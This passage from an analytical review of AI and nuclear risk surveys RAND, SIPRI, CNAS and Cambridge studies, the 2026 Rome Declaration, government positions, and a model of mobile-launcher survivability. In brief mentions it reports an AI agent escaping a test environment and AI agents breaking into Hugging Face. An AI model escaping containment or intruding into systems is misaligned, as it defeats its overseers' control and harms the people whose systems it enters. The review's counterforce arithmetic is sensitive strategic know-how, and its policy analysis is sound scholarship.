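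Geist and Lohn also wrote that progress in AI was already contributing to Russia's return to large silo-based missiles such as the Sarmat, because Moscow feared that the United States would learn to find its mobile launchers. Russian military writers certainly had that fear, and the example shows that fear of better targeting can shape an arsenal. But Geist and Lohn do not show that AI contributed more to Russia's fear than American missile defences or precision weapons did, or that Russia would not have acquired the Sarmat without progress in AI.

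### SIPRI's regional volumes and final report

SIPRI's researchers thought that most earlier work was too abstract and too Western. In a two-year project, they held regional workshops in Sweden, China and Sri Lanka, and another workshop in New York. *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on Strategic Stability and Nuclear Risk* (2019), the first of the project's three essay collections, contains the views of 14 experts from Europe and North America. Volumes on East Asia and South Asia followed in October 2019 and April 2020. Participants and contributors came from 19 countries (counting Taiwan), including China, Russia, India and Pakistan.

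The final report, *Artificial Intelligence, Strategic Stability and Nuclear Risk* (Boulanin, Saalman and colleagues, 2020), added a survey of published evidence on the AI plans of the eight declared nuclear-armed states, a group that excludes Israel. All eight had made AI a priority, but they were at very different stages. The United States had published by far the most detailed military plans, which often served as a benchmark in Chinese and Russian documents. Britain and France had only begun to set out theirs, and India and Pakistan had published even less. None of the eight had revealed much about AI in nuclear forces.

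The project began with the hypothesis that AI's effect on stability would vary by region. Its conclusions support this, though they rest more on reasoning than on measurement. Where one side is stronger, AI could widen the gap and put the weaker side's deterrent in doubt. If the weaker side adopted AI successfully, the gap could narrow and both sides could come to accept that they are vulnerable. Between roughly equal rivals, AI might even calm a crisis by giving leaders confidence that they could manage it. This was a change of emphasis from RAND's workshops, which had treated advanced AI mainly as a source of instability.

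Boulanin and colleagues agreed with Geist and Lohn that a technology can do harm before it works. A state that sees its rival investing in AI may fear for its future second-strike capability, and raise the alert level of its weapons or automate its launch procedures in response. But they were more cautious about how much AI matters. They found it hard to imagine AI alone setting off a nuclear war, and thought political tension, poor communication and badly judged signals would matter at least as much. Petr Topychkanov, who edited the South Asian volume, warned in SIPRI's announcement against both overestimating the danger and doing nothing about it.

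Boulanin and colleagues had a better answer than RAND on what arms control could do. Workshop participants largely thought limits on developing military AI were neither feasible nor desirable, because the technology has so many uses and changes so fast. But all of them were uneasy about using AI to automate nuclear command completely, which they considered morally wrong and likely to increase the risk of accidental war. Boulanin and colleagues therefore thought nuclear states might accept a ban on complete automation, which would leave them free to use AI elsewhere.

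Such a ban would be hard to enforce because inspectors would have to read the code of a nuclear command system, which no government is likely to allow. The ban might therefore have to do without verification, like the 1972 treaty on biological weapons. The Soviet Union signed that treaty and then ran a huge secret weapons programme in breach of it.

The report recommends that governments learn about the risks and publish more about their AI plans, including the limits they set on AI in nuclear forces. They could also work together to make AI safe and secure, and agree on concrete limits to its nuclear uses. Governments could take these steps in this order or at the same time.

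Boulanin and colleagues expected AI to enter nuclear forces slowly and steadily, which fits Kristensen and Korda's account of nuclear command in 2026. But Kristensen and Korda have to rely partly on assumption, which shows how little governments have done to follow the advice of Boulanin's team on openness. The US-China agreement of September 2026 on an AI dialogue is closer to what Boulanin's team wanted.

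The report covers only narrow AI and states that even the most optimistic researchers expected general AI to remain science fiction for the foreseeable future. Six years later, companies and governments are openly competing to build it. The report's conclusions about sensors and warning systems do not depend on that forecast, but they offer little guidance on what a state might do if it thought a rival was close to superintelligence.

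### The temptation to automate

In December 2019, between SIPRI's second and third volumes, Michael Horowitz, Paul Scharre and Alexander Velez-Green published *A Stable Nuclear Future?*. Horowitz is a political scientist at the University of Pennsylvania, and the other two came from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington research institute. They reasoned from deterrence theory, the history of automation and public information about weapons, and held no workshops. The paper covers nuclear command, nuclear delivery vehicles and conventional weapons in turn.

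Their most distinctive argument is that states are more likely to take risks with automation when they fear a disarming attack. Such a state may accept a greater chance of error to ensure retaliation, while a government confident in its second strike has little reason to hand decisions to a machine. The Soviet Union's interest in automatic launch fits this pattern, since Soviet leaders feared at the time that an American strike would kill them before they could respond. The argument implies that a state's strength alone can make its rival's command system more dangerous.

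The three also warned about nuclear weapons on uncrewed vehicles, which might be lost or behave unpredictably where nobody could recall them. They thought the need to fight at machine speed, together with automation bias, could cause unintended escalation in a conventional war. But they expected well-designed automation to make nuclear operations more reliable and give leaders more time, so they advised continuing to use automation while avoiding its riskiest forms.

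As of 2026, no state is publicly known to have given an AI system authority to launch nuclear weapons. This does not refute the argument about frightened states, because a government that had done so might well keep it secret. Russia's Poseidon, a nuclear-powered underwater drone designed to carry a nuclear warhead, is the clearest example of the uncrewed vehicles that raised concern. Geist and Lohn had already described it, under its earlier name Status-6, as a response to American missile defences and counterforce weapons.

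In March 2021, the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence published a report on US competitiveness in AI. Congress had created the 15-member commission, and Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, chaired it. After consulting officials, companies and researchers, the commission concluded that the United States was unprepared to compete in AI. Most of its recommendations were about moving faster, including having the armed forces ready to use AI widely by 2025.

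They wanted Washington to state publicly that only human beings can authorise the use of nuclear weapons, and to seek the same commitment from Russia and China. They opposed a global ban on autonomous weapons, partly because they doubted that rivals would comply. A pledge about nuclear launch is no easier to check, but a government gives up little by making one if its leaders already intend to keep the decision for themselves.

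Governments have taken up the nuclear recommendation to an unusual degree. The Biden administration adopted a human-in-the-loop policy in its 2022 review of nuclear forces, and in November 2024 Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Russia was not part of that understanding, which does not rule out an AI adviser of the kind RAND imagined.

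### Military AI as a global catastrophic risk

Maas and colleagues, who worked at a Cambridge centre that studies threats to human survival, reviewed existing research to assess whether military AI could kill on a global scale. They defined a global catastrophe as an event that kills at least a million people across several regions within minutes to several years. They acknowledge that any such threshold is open to dispute; earlier writers had set theirs between 10,000 and 10 million deaths.

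Swarms of small autonomous drones seemed unlikely to meet this test in the near future. The physicist Anthony Aguirre had estimated that a drone able to kill one person might cost $100. If half failed, killing 100,000 people would take 200,000 drones costing $20 million, or $40 million if delivery doubled the cost. On the same assumptions, killing a million people would take two million drones and cost $400 million. Many governments could afford that, so the obstacle would be making and delivering the drones. A 2019 forecast put worldwide purchases of attack drones at only about 2,000 over the next decade, although shops and websites sold some five million consumer drones in 2020.

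The war in Ukraine has made that forecast outdated. Ukraine's government says the country made well over a million small drones in 2024. Most of them need a human pilot and have a short range, so the finding may still hold, but production is a much weaker obstacle than it looked in 2022. Maas and colleagues had allowed for this, noting that a large war between major powers could quickly change industrial conditions. They also pointed out that states wanting to kill a million people already have nuclear weapons that can do so.

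They judged the combination of AI and nuclear weapons much more dangerous, and listed six routes by which AI could lead to nuclear escalation:

1. **Automated decisions.** A state lets AI authorise a launch, or choose targets after a launch order, with little human supervision.
2. **Pressure on human decisions.** AI speeds up a conflict, or leaders believe that it will, and they act in haste.
3. **Failures in surrounding systems.** AI goes wrong in something that nuclear forces depend on, such as an electricity grid or an intelligence database.
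4. **Bad information.** AI-made disinformation leaves leaders unsure what is happening, perhaps because a third party wants two rivals to fight.
5. **Cyberattack.** An attacker uses AI to break into NC3, or attacks a system with both conventional and nuclear roles and so appears to be attacking NC3.
6. **Damage to strategic stability.** AI helps a state to track its rival's submarines or other nuclear forces, or competition leads states to field unsafe systems too early.

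These routes could lead a state to attack deliberately because it thinks it can win, or by mistake because its information is wrong. The list is useful because most of these dangers would remain even if every government kept a person in charge of the launch, but it does not rank the routes or estimate how likely each is. Maas and colleagues saw little interest among governments in the first route, and nothing known by 2026 contradicts them.

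The fifth route seems more plausible now than in 2022, when Maas and colleagues knew of no state that systematically used AI for offensive cyber operations. The Hugging Face break-in of 2026 showed that AI agents can carry out such operations, though a commercial platform is a far easier target than a nuclear command network.

The chapter calls for more joint research by specialists in AI, nuclear weapons and catastrophic risk. It also asks armed forces to set limits on military AI and to make their buying procedures clearer. It suggests that the taboo against using nuclear weapons might extend to some uses of AI with them.

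### Agreement among experts and how much it is worth

All the reports from 2018 onwards accept that AI could make nuclear war more likely even if no machine has the power to launch. Those from RAND, SIPRI and Cambridge also stress that a mistaken belief about a rival's AI can be as dangerous as the AI itself. The reports disagree more about remedies. Most participants in RAND's final workshop thought limits on AI were unworkable, while Boulanin and colleagues thought a narrow ban was possible. Maas and colleagues were more hopeful about limits in general, because states had previously held back from weapons such as blinding lasers.

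This agreement would be stronger evidence if the groups had worked separately, but the same few dozen specialists often read and advised one another. Boulanin and colleagues cite Geist and Lohn's study and Horowitz's work as notable earlier research. Maas and colleagues took their third route from Shahar Avin and S. M. Amadae, who had written on the subject for SIPRI's first volume.

The findings also depended on who attended the meetings. Geist and Lohn acknowledge that the AI engineers at their workshops were probably more interested in safety than most of their colleagues, so the Complacents may have been under-represented. People who think AI will make little difference to nuclear war have less reason to spend a day discussing it. SIPRI drew participants from a wider range of countries, which reduced one kind of bias, but they too had chosen to attend workshops on this subject.

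None of the reports estimates how much AI raises the probability of nuclear war. RAND's launcher model, SIPRI's collection of official plans and the drone prices and sales that Maas and colleagues gathered provide data on what weapons can do and what governments intend. The reports' conclusions about whether a leader would use nuclear weapons rest on expert judgement and a few Cold War crises and false alarms, in which computers were much simpler than today's. Better evidence would include records of how AI performs in warning centres and military exercises, but governments keep most of those secret.

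## Reports and declarations that treat the two races together, 2023 to 2026

At its meeting in Chicago, the Nobel Laureate Assembly (2025) called nuclear war the only challenge that "could end civilization in an afternoon". A year later, a larger assembly near Rome, organised by some of the same people, warned of an AI race as dangerous as the nuclear one. Before 2023, most experts asked whether AI might make nuclear war more likely. Since then, a growing number have treated competition over AI as a danger in its own right, and some want governments to restrain both races together.

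### The nuclear race as a model for the AI race

Dan Hendrycks, Mantas Mazeika and Thomas Woodside of the Center for AI Safety, an American research group, compare the two races at length in *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023). They focus on why rivals take risks that none of them wants. During the Cold War, each superpower added weapons for fear of falling behind, and both ended up in more danger. Hendrycks and his colleagues think states and companies building AI are under the same pressure.

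They illustrate it with invented numbers. Suppose military leaders see a 10 per cent chance that more autonomous weapons would lead to a loss of control over superhuman AI, and perhaps to human extinction. They also see a 99 per cent chance of losing a war if they hold back. Leaders who think defeat would destroy their country may accept the 10 per cent risk. If two rivals each took that risk independently, the chance that at least one lost control would be 19 per cent, and neither would have gained a lead.

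Hendrycks and his colleagues also imagine how such a race might end. Armed forces first ask AI for advice and find the advice good. A new weapon then shortens the time available to respond to an attack, so commanders reluctantly let AI systems retaliate on their own. Every government would prefer that they all automate less, but none trusts the others to hold back. Eventually one system falsely detects an attack and retaliates.

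Competition between governments is Jervis's Stag Hunt, so they could escape it if they could reassure each other. Competition between companies is closer to the Prisoner's Dilemma, because a firm may profit from getting ahead even if it is sure its competitors will go slowly.

The evidence is mostly historical. In the "flash crash" of 2010, automated trading programs helped erase about a trillion dollars in share value within minutes. Ford sold the Pinto despite knowing that its fuel tank could explode in a crash. These cases show that competitors accept known dangers and that automated systems can magnify a small disturbance, but not that any government has knowingly risked extinction to avoid defeat.

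The two races are less alike in what second place is worth. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* (2026), a guest commentary, points out that Britain launched 29 large warships between 1908 and 1912 and Germany only 17, yet the German fleet remained a threat throughout the First World War. China has deterred the United States with about 16 per cent as many warheads. In AI, by contrast, leaders seem to regard falling behind as total defeat. They may be wrong, but a government that believes the winner of the AI race takes everything has no obvious place to stop. A nuclear state can decide that it has enough weapons once it is sure it can retaliate, though several have gone on building well past that point.

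In SIPRI's 2025 yearbook, its director, Dan Smith, warned of a new nuclear arms race that could be riskier than the last. He expected AI, cyber weapons, missile defences and other technologies to make it harder to tell who was ahead, and thought that arms control based mainly on counting warheads would no longer be enough.

### Warnings about military AI

Several reports from this period deal with the military AI race but are more cautious about comparing it with the nuclear one. Michael Klare's *Assessing the Dangers* (2023), published by the Arms Control Association, covers autonomous weapons, hypersonic missiles, cyberattacks and software that helps commanders make decisions. Klare feared that together they would blur the line between conventional and nuclear war. He recommended starting with public education and unofficial talks and eventually moving to formal agreements. Vladislav Chernavskikh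 and Jules Palayer's *Impact of Military Artificial Intelligence on Nuclear Escalation Risk* (2025), a SIPRI paper, likewise looks beyond nuclear command to AI in conventional forces.

Denise Garcia, a political scientist at Northeastern University, goes further by treating AI in military decision-making as a risk of its own in *Global Catastrophic Risks 2026*, the Global Challenges Foundation's survey of the greatest threats to humanity (Garcia, 2026). She thinks the most serious long-term danger is AI in NC3, where it could cause false alarms, give hackers new ways in and make states less confident that they could retaliate. She also expects AI to speed up a crisis so much that leaders feel they must approve a response before they understand what is happening.

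Garcia lists references, including the SIPRI paper, but does not tie them to particular claims, so readers cannot easily tell which of these dangers anyone has observed. Her argument about secrecy is more persuasive because it needs little new evidence. She argues that governments hide what their military AI can do, so their rivals assume the worst and speed up their own programmes.

She recommends permanent international bodies, greater openness, legal accountability and technical safeguards, but acknowledges that agreement will be hard. The UN talks on autonomous weapons in Geneva work by consensus, so one government can block them. The General Assembly could act with a two-thirds majority, but the states with the most advanced weapons might ignore the result.

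The best-known warning of the period is the Doomsday Clock, which the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists uses to show how close it thinks humanity is to destroying itself. In January 2026 the Bulletin moved the clock from 89 to 85 seconds before midnight, the closest it has ever been. Its experts considered AI alongside hostility between the nuclear powers, climate change and biological threats, so AI Frontiers overstates AI's part when it attributes the move to fear of AI in nuclear decisions. On AI, the experts worried about disinformation as well as military uses, and they urged the United States, Russia and China to discuss guidelines for AI in their armed forces, especially in nuclear command.

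The Doomsday Clock reflects a panel's judgement and does not measure probability. It stood at 12 minutes to midnight in 1963, a year after the Cuban Missile Crisis. Nobody can convert a four-second move into a change in the chance of nuclear war, or work out how much of the move was due to AI.

### From Chicago to Rome

According to Pugwash's *Nobel Laureate Assembly for the Prevention of Nuclear War* (2025), two Nobel laureates in physics, Brian Schmidt and David Gross, proposed the Chicago assembly after laureates issued a warning about nuclear war at Mainau, Germany, in 2024. Pugwash, an organisation of scientists that has worked against nuclear weapons since the 1950s, and the Bulletin were among the hosts. About 20 laureates and 60 nuclear experts met from 14 to 16 July 2025, ending on the 80th anniversary of the first atomic test.

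One of the nine groups of requests in their declaration concerns AI. The signatories asked nuclear-armed states to strengthen human control over nuclear command and allow more time to check a warning and decide on a response. They also wanted at least two people to take part in any decision to use nuclear weapons, because humans are as fallible as AI. The other requests concern familiar subjects such as nuclear testing, missile defence and a successor to New START. The signatories wanted to abolish nuclear weapons eventually but accepted that fear of nuclear war had helped to keep some countries at peace.

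The Rome assembly, held from 14 to 16 July 2026, was more than twice as large. International Physicians for the Prevention of Nuclear War (IPPNW) and the Nobel assembly started it, and the Vatican hosted it at Castel Gandolfo, the Pope's summer residence. It followed *Magnifica Humanitas*, a formal letter in which Pope Leo XIV had asked governments and the public not to leave decisions about AI to technology companies. Schmidt had a practical reason to welcome the Vatican's help, telling reporters that he might reach a million people while the Pope could reach two billion, according to Religion Watch's *On/File* (2026).

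More than 200 people attended. Clarke (2026), in *Nobel Laureates Call for Slowing AI, Nuclear Arms Races*, lists AI specialists from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, nuclear experts from more than 30 institutions and leaders of several religions. The usual figure of 30 laureates includes organisations that have won the prize, according to Aleteia's *Nobel laureates call for end of AI-assisted nuclear arms race* (2026). Diaz-Maurin and Mecklin (2026), in *AI for peace*, report that more than a dozen laureates signed the final text in Rome on 16 July. The signatories included Juan Manuel Santos, a former president of Colombia, and Denis Mukwege, a Congolese surgeon. Company employees took part in the discussions, but this did not commit their employers to anything.

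The claim that the two races are equally dangerous came from the organisers, and Clarke reports that it was already in the material they prepared for the conference. The Australian National University's *Professor Toni Erskine speaks at Global Nobel Laureates Assembly* (2026) records that participants, including Erskine, discussed the draft. The participants therefore endorsed the comparison but did not arrive at it by weighing evidence over three days.

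### The Rome Declaration

The assembly produced *Humanity at the Threshold*, usually known as the Rome Declaration, which the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists and The Elders both published. Its signatories believe that AI in nuclear systems leaves little time for human judgement in a crisis, or even replaces that judgement. They also fear that cyberattacks, which AI makes more powerful, could damage the systems on which civilians and nuclear forces depend, and that false information made with AI could destroy the trust states need to negotiate and verify agreements.

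The signatories give two further reasons. They expect AI to cause mass unemployment and sharpen economic competition between nuclear-armed states. They also think that a small number of countries and companies control the most advanced AI, and that this gives those countries and companies little reason to cooperate.

The declaration then sets out six principles:

1. *Disarming the next arms race.* Governments, companies and researchers should share the benefits of AI and hold back from its most destabilising uses.
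2. *Responsible development.* Developers should publish the principles that guide their models and be liable if the models break them. Nobody should let AI systems improve themselves without human involvement unless people can monitor and stop the process.
3. *Responsible use.* No automated system should make the final decision to launch a nuclear weapon. Nuclear states should regularly check whether anyone could use AI to take control of their forces or manipulate them.
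4. *Responsible governance.* Governments and companies should make a coordinated slowdown of frontier AI possible, with shared ways to verify it and independent tests of AI systems.
5. *Responsible leadership.* Young people should learn about nuclear weapons, AI and other catastrophic threats, and have a part in dealing with them.
6. *Nuclear disarmament.* Nuclear states should lower alert levels, give up launch on warning, stop enlarging their arsenals and negotiate the elimination of nuclear weapons within an agreed period.

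The third principle includes the declaration's most concrete proposal, a treaty to ban the "reckless integration" of AI into nuclear command, control and launch systems. The word "reckless" may help governments to agree, since none would defend recklessness, but the signatories do not define it. A government could sign such a treaty and still use AI to assess warnings or suggest targets, arguing that it does so carefully. The signatories also do not specify how anyone would verify compliance. The ban on complete automation that Boulanin and colleagues considered in 2020 was narrower and more clearly defined, but it would have been no easier to verify.

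In a speech to the assembly, published by the Arms Control Association, Kimball suggested rules that would give the treaty more substance. States would keep warning software physically disconnected from launch systems, not let AI choose nuclear targets, and report regularly to an international expert group on how they use AI in nuclear command. Kimball also wanted the five oldest nuclear powers to freeze their missile launchers and bombers at current numbers. He estimated that the United States and Russia have fewer than 800 each, China about 550 including empty silos, and France and Britain about 96 between them.

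### Evidence behind the declaration

The Rome Declaration cites no sources, which is normal for a public appeal. The notes to Kimball's speech best support his claims about what armed forces are doing. He quotes American commanders who say that AI helps them make faster decisions and analyse large amounts of data. His argument about the consequences depends more on expert opinion. Jack Shanahan, a retired general and the first head of the Pentagon's AI centre, has warned that combining many sources of data with AI could give leaders false confidence in what they think they know. Kimball gives no source for his claim that better tracking of nuclear forces would encourage states to strike first, although earlier studies had explored the idea.

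| Claim in the declaration | Evidence available | How much it supports the claim |
|---|---|---|
| AI leaves less time for human judgement in a nuclear crisis | The 2021 American AI commission, quoted by Kimball, expected AI to speed up targeting | It shows that armed forces want speed, but nobody has observed the effect in a nuclear crisis |
| AI makes cyberattacks on strategic systems more dangerous | AI agents broke into Hugging Face in 2026 | The danger is real, but a commercial platform is far less protected than nuclear command |
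| False information made with AI undermines trust and verification | AI Frontiers reports that American and Pakistani leaders have reacted to AI-made images | Leaders can be fooled, but satellites and inspectors do not rely on social media |
| AI will cause mass job loss and sharpen rivalry between nuclear states | No source in the declaration or in Kimball's speech | This is a forecast about jobs followed by another about politics |
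| Control of AI by a few countries and companies weakens cooperation | No source in the declaration or in Kimball's speech | The concentration is plain, but having fewer parties could also make a deal easier |
| The AI race is as dangerous as the nuclear race | No source and no common measure | The claim is a judgement that readers cannot test |

### Replies to the declaration

Nikita Gryazin, a fellow at a London research group, agrees that governments cannot consider the two races separately. But in the European Leadership Network's *Beyond the Rome Declaration* (2026), published eleven days after the signing, he argues that the races need different remedies. In his view, states can reduce and eventually eliminate their nuclear stockpiles, but they cannot do the same with AI because it is already part of intelligence work, military planning and cyber operations.

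Gryazin thinks a treaty deserves serious consideration but would take too long to be the first step. He would begin with measures that give leaders more time, since time is what AI is most likely to take away in a crisis. States could lower the alert level of their weapons, test their hotlines regularly, warn each other about exercises that involve autonomous systems, and voluntarily exchange their national rules on human control. His model is the Vienna Document, under which European states tell each other about their forces and major military activities.

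He also sets a minimum standard for human control. Leaders must know when AI has produced an assessment, be able to question its assumptions, and have enough time and authority to reject it. This is stricter than requiring a person to give the final order, and it could be the basis for the regular safety reviews that the declaration recommends. Gryazin writes that an OpenAI agent's recent escape from a test environment does not prove that a language model could break into nuclear command, but does show why developers' assurances are not enough.

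A more basic disagreement is about slowing frontier AI. The day before the Rome assembly opened, 20 specialists met in the city to discuss AI and nuclear weapons. Pugwash's *Rome workshop on AI and Nuclear Weapons* (2026), which summarises their views without claiming a consensus, recommends rules for military uses of AI, not for all AI development. It also concludes that a single treaty would probably not be enough. Its suggestions include better ways to authenticate orders, limits on unannounced software updates and agreements not to attack nuclear command systems. Such rules may be enough if the danger comes mainly from what armed forces do with AI. They would do little about a general AI system that was dangerous in itself, which the declaration's limits on self-improvement are meant to address.

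Some support for the slowdown came from inside the industry. On 29 July more than 1,300 AI developers and company leaders warned that they might be close to automating AI research, and that progress could then become too fast for them to control. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for slowing down. They did not ask for an immediate slowdown, and Clarke calls the request vague.

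IPPNW drew the more radical conclusion that the only answer is to eliminate nuclear weapons. Ruth Mitchell, who chairs its board, argued in Peace and Health Blog's *Global Nobel Laureates call for the abolition of nuclear weapons* (2026) that AI has already begun to enter nuclear systems and that nobody can reverse the process. Abolition would end the risk, but it is doubtful that the process is irreversible. Armed forces can remove software or keep it disconnected from weapons, and the declaration's own treaty would make little sense if they could not. Abolition would also take many years, during which the nuclear powers would still need rules for AI.

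### The case against fearing a launching machine

AI Frontiers published its commentary in June 2026, before the Rome assembly's declaration. It makes the strongest case that public debate focuses on the wrong danger. Governments will not let AI decide on a nuclear launch, it argues, because an enemy could feed the system misleading data, no nuclear war has provided training examples, and leaders want to keep the decision for themselves. Dictators guard their power especially closely, and an elected leader who proposed handing the decision to a machine would probably lose office. A study of more than 9,000 AI-related requests for proposals from the Chinese armed forces found none for using AI in nuclear decisions.

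Nuclear forces also need AI less than conventional forces do. Most nuclear targets are large and chosen in advance, while conventional forces may have to find small, moving targets and strike them repeatedly. In the first four weeks of the 2026 war with Iran, American forces hit more than 10,000 targets, using AI to help sort the information.

The commentary predicts that AI will make war between humans more likely in three ways: rivals that race for AI will feel less secure, leaders will misjudge each other's strength, and new weapons will leave them less time to decide. Its main example of such a weapon is the hypersonic glide missile, which flies no faster than an ordinary long-range missile but can manoeuvre around sensors and so come much closer before anyone detects it. The commentary estimates that this could cut the time for a decision from 15 to 30 minutes down to less than ten.

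Much of this is compatible with the Rome Declaration, whose signatories also worry about haste and false information. The two documents differ mainly on AI as an adviser. The commentary holds that no leader would blindly follow a machine's advice against their own judgement. But AI that selects the information or options a leader sees can shape that judgement without visibly contradicting it. The commentary's own examples of leaders misled by AI-made images show how this could happen.

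It recommends limiting hypersonic missiles, which inspectors could count, and improving defences to reduce the incentive to race. But between nuclear powers, better missile defences can intensify the arms race.

### How governments have responded

No nuclear-armed government is known to have responded directly to the Rome Declaration by December 2026. Their positions have to be inferred from UN votes and speeches, some of which came before the declaration.

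In December 2025 the General Assembly demanded that, until nuclear weapons are eliminated, humans keep control of nuclear command systems, including those that use AI. The vote was 118 to 9, with 44 abstentions (United Nations, *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee*). None of the nine nuclear-armed states voted in favour. The United States, Russia, Britain, France, Israel and North Korea voted against, while China, India and Pakistan abstained, according to RSIS (2026), a research school in Singapore.

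Several of these governments have promised not to let machines decide on nuclear war, so the vote does not mean that they want to. They may have objected to the reference to elimination or to UN oversight of their command systems. India, for example, abstained on the resolution, but ten months later, in October 2026, its representative told the UN that humans should take any decision to use nuclear weapons, according to News India Times' *India Pushes For "Human-in-the-Loop" AI Controls and Legal No-First-Use Pledges* (2026).

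Countries without nuclear weapons have been more willing to act. On 4 December 2026 the 75 parties to the treaty banning nuclear weapons called on nuclear states to keep their weapons under human control, and warned about AI in command and early-warning systems. All nine nuclear-armed states boycotted the conference, according to WSOC-TV's *UN conference urges nuclear nations to ensure human control of all weapons*. The separate UN talks on autonomous weapons ended in November with a plan to develop rules by 2028. Arab News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) attributes the weak result to Russian opposition.

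Russia has promoted its own resolution, but it deals only with civilian AI. A General Assembly committee approved it in November by 79 votes to 57, with 42 abstentions, according to CNews' *Россия добилась принятия в ООН своей резолюции о развитии ИИ* (2026). It calls for wider access to AI for developing countries and opposes a monopoly by a few states and companies. Western governments voted against it, mainly because of its provisions on sharing technology.

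The coordinated slowdown in the declaration's fourth principle faces the most direct opposition. At a Security Council meeting in September 2026, the American representative rejected global governance of AI, while China called for limits and closer cooperation. Fu Cong, China's ambassador to the UN, accused some major powers of trying to preserve their technological lead through monopoly. Trump had told the UN that the United States was well ahead of China in AI and meant to stay there. The two governments agreed that month to hold regular talks, but these do not commit either to slow down.

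## AI that finds nuclear forces, and the pressure to build more of them

AI could make nuclear arsenals grow most directly by making states fear a first strike. Satellites, drones and underwater microphones collect far more data than human analysts can examine. AI could sort through this data to find and track missile launchers and submarines that had been safe because they were hidden. A state that doubted enough of its weapons would survive an attack might build more, disperse them earlier in a crisis or prepare to launch them sooner. Specialists have argued for years about whether better tracking of nuclear forces would encourage states to strike first.

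As the RAND and SIPRI reports pointed out, the owner may do all this even if the search would fail. How well the search works still matters, because an unfounded fear should be easier to calm.

### How many launchers would survive

Suppose a state has N missile launchers and moves them around to hide them. An attacker has a chance q of locating any one launcher, and fires n warheads at each one it locates. Each warhead has a chance p of destroying its target. All n warheads miss with probability (1 − p)^n, so the attack destroys a located launcher with probability 1 − (1 − p)^n. The expected number of survivors is

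S = N × (1 − q × (1 − (1 − p)^n))

A hypothetical state has 100 launchers, and an attacker fires two warheads at each one it finds. Each warhead has an 80 per cent chance of destroying the launcher, so the pair has a 96 per cent chance. If the attacker finds half the launchers, 52 survive. If better sensors and software let it find 90 per cent, only about 14 survive.

| | Launchers | Share the attacker finds | Warheads it fires | Survivors |
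|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 100 | 50% | 100 | 52 |
| After the sensors improve | 100 | 90% | 180 | 14 |
| After the owner builds more | 382 | 90% | 688 | 52 |

After this buildup, the attacker faces the same retaliation as at the start, but the owner has 282 more launchers and the attacker needs 588 more warheads.

Extra warheads cannot make up for poor sensors. If the attacker can find only half of the 100 launchers, the other 50 will survive however many warheads it fires, because it doesn't know where to aim them. AI could therefore matter a great deal by helping the attacker find launchers, even though it doesn't change the missiles.

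If an average of 14 of the 100 launchers survive, and each launcher's fate is independent of the others, the attacker has less than one chance in two million of destroying them all. For an even chance, it would need a 99.3 per cent probability of finding and destroying each one. A small arsenal is much more exposed. If the defender had only ten launchers, an attacker with the same sensors and warheads would destroy all of them about 23 per cent of the time. Defense Priorities, a Washington research group, reports the view that smaller nuclear states therefore have reason to "go early and go massively" in a crisis.

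In practice, the launchers' chances of being found are linked, because a single flaw in a radio system might reveal all of them and successful jamming might hide them all. An attacker cannot be sure beforehand which will happen, and that uncertainty helps deter an attack.

Experts disagree about how many survivors are enough. *Deterrence and Arms Control in an Era of Rapid Technological Change* (2023), by the American political scientist Daryl Press, describes optimists who think that even a small chance of losing a couple of cities will deter almost any attacker. By that standard, 14 survivors would be plenty, and the owner would not need to build more. Pessimists answer that deterrence has to work on a desperate enemy in the middle of a war, so retaliation must be certain. Press observes that almost every nuclear state holds its own forces to the pessimists' standard. Governments are therefore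 likely to react to a fall from 52 to 14, even if the optimists are right.

### Accurate missiles made hiding more important

*The New Era of Counterforce* (Lieber and Press, 2017) made the best-known case that nuclear forces are becoming easier to destroy. Their summary for the Belfer Center, *Nuclear Deterrence in the Computer Age*, lists three ways to protect these forces: hardening them, hiding them and having many of them. Accurate missiles make hardening less effective, better sensors make hiding less effective, and arms cuts since the Cold War have reduced the number of weapons.

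Their figures are strongest on hardening. A warhead from an American submarine had about a 9 per cent chance of destroying a hardened silo in 1985 and about a 90 per cent chance in 2017. Nobody can hide a silo, so q is 1. One warhead aimed at each of 200 silos would have left about 182 intact in 1985 and about 20 in 2017, and a second warhead at each would have reduced the 20 to about two.

Press adds that planners used to aim no more than two warheads at a silo, because the first explosions could destroy or deflect the warheads that followed. Greater accuracy has eased that problem and also allows smaller explosions. The radius within which a warhead destroys its target grows with the cube root of its explosive power, so a missile that lands twice as close can destroy the same target with an eighth of the power. A more accurate warhead can also explode in the air, which produces much less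 fallout than an explosion on the ground. A leader who expects fewer civilian deaths may be more willing to order such an attack. All of these claims rest on calculations, because nobody has tested a nuclear warhead on a rival's working silo.

AI had little to do with these gains, which came mainly from better guidance and fuses. It matters indirectly, because states that can no longer count on their silos have to rely more on hiding their weapons, and AI threatens to make that harder.

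The evidence here is thinner. Lieber and Press recall that the American-led coalition had enormous difficulty finding Iraq's mobile missiles in the 1991 Gulf War. They argue that the United States could now use radar satellites, drones, ground sensors and faster data processing to find such missiles, though they still called this a major challenge. Six years later Press was more confident, arguing that AI is good at detecting faint patterns in noise and would improve as engineers trained it on more recordings of launchers and submarines. He described what such software should be able to do but gave no detection rates from a real search.

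### Following a launcher that moves

A photograph of a mobile launcher is soon out of date. Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green report in *A Stable Nuclear Future?* that some advocates of the tracking argument assume satellites could pass over a country's roads every 24 minutes, with drones and other aircraft helping to fill the gaps. A launcher driving at 40 kilometres an hour would cover 16 kilometres between passes and another 20 during the half-hour flight of a missile from another continent. Horowitz and his colleagues think the harder problem is that an attacker must find and follow all of a country's launchers at the same time. RAND's launcher model also suggested that good tracking alone would not be enough.

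Thomas MacDonald tested the idea in more detail in his doctoral thesis at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, *Hide and Seek* (2021). He designed fleets of radar satellites, simulated how often they would detect launchers, and worked out how many warheads an attacker would need to cover the area where each launcher might be. Tracking the launchers would take at least 50 satellites and cost a few hundred billion dollars. MacDonald found that the launchers' owner could defeat the system with countermeasures that were cheap or already available, so he thought it unlikely to upset strategic stability.

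The cost estimate may be out of date. SpaceX has made launches much cheaper, and its Starlink network alone has more than 10,000 satellites, so a fleet of 50 no longer seems prohibitively expensive. But MacDonald's conclusion rested mainly on the countermeasures, which remain available even if satellites are cheaper.

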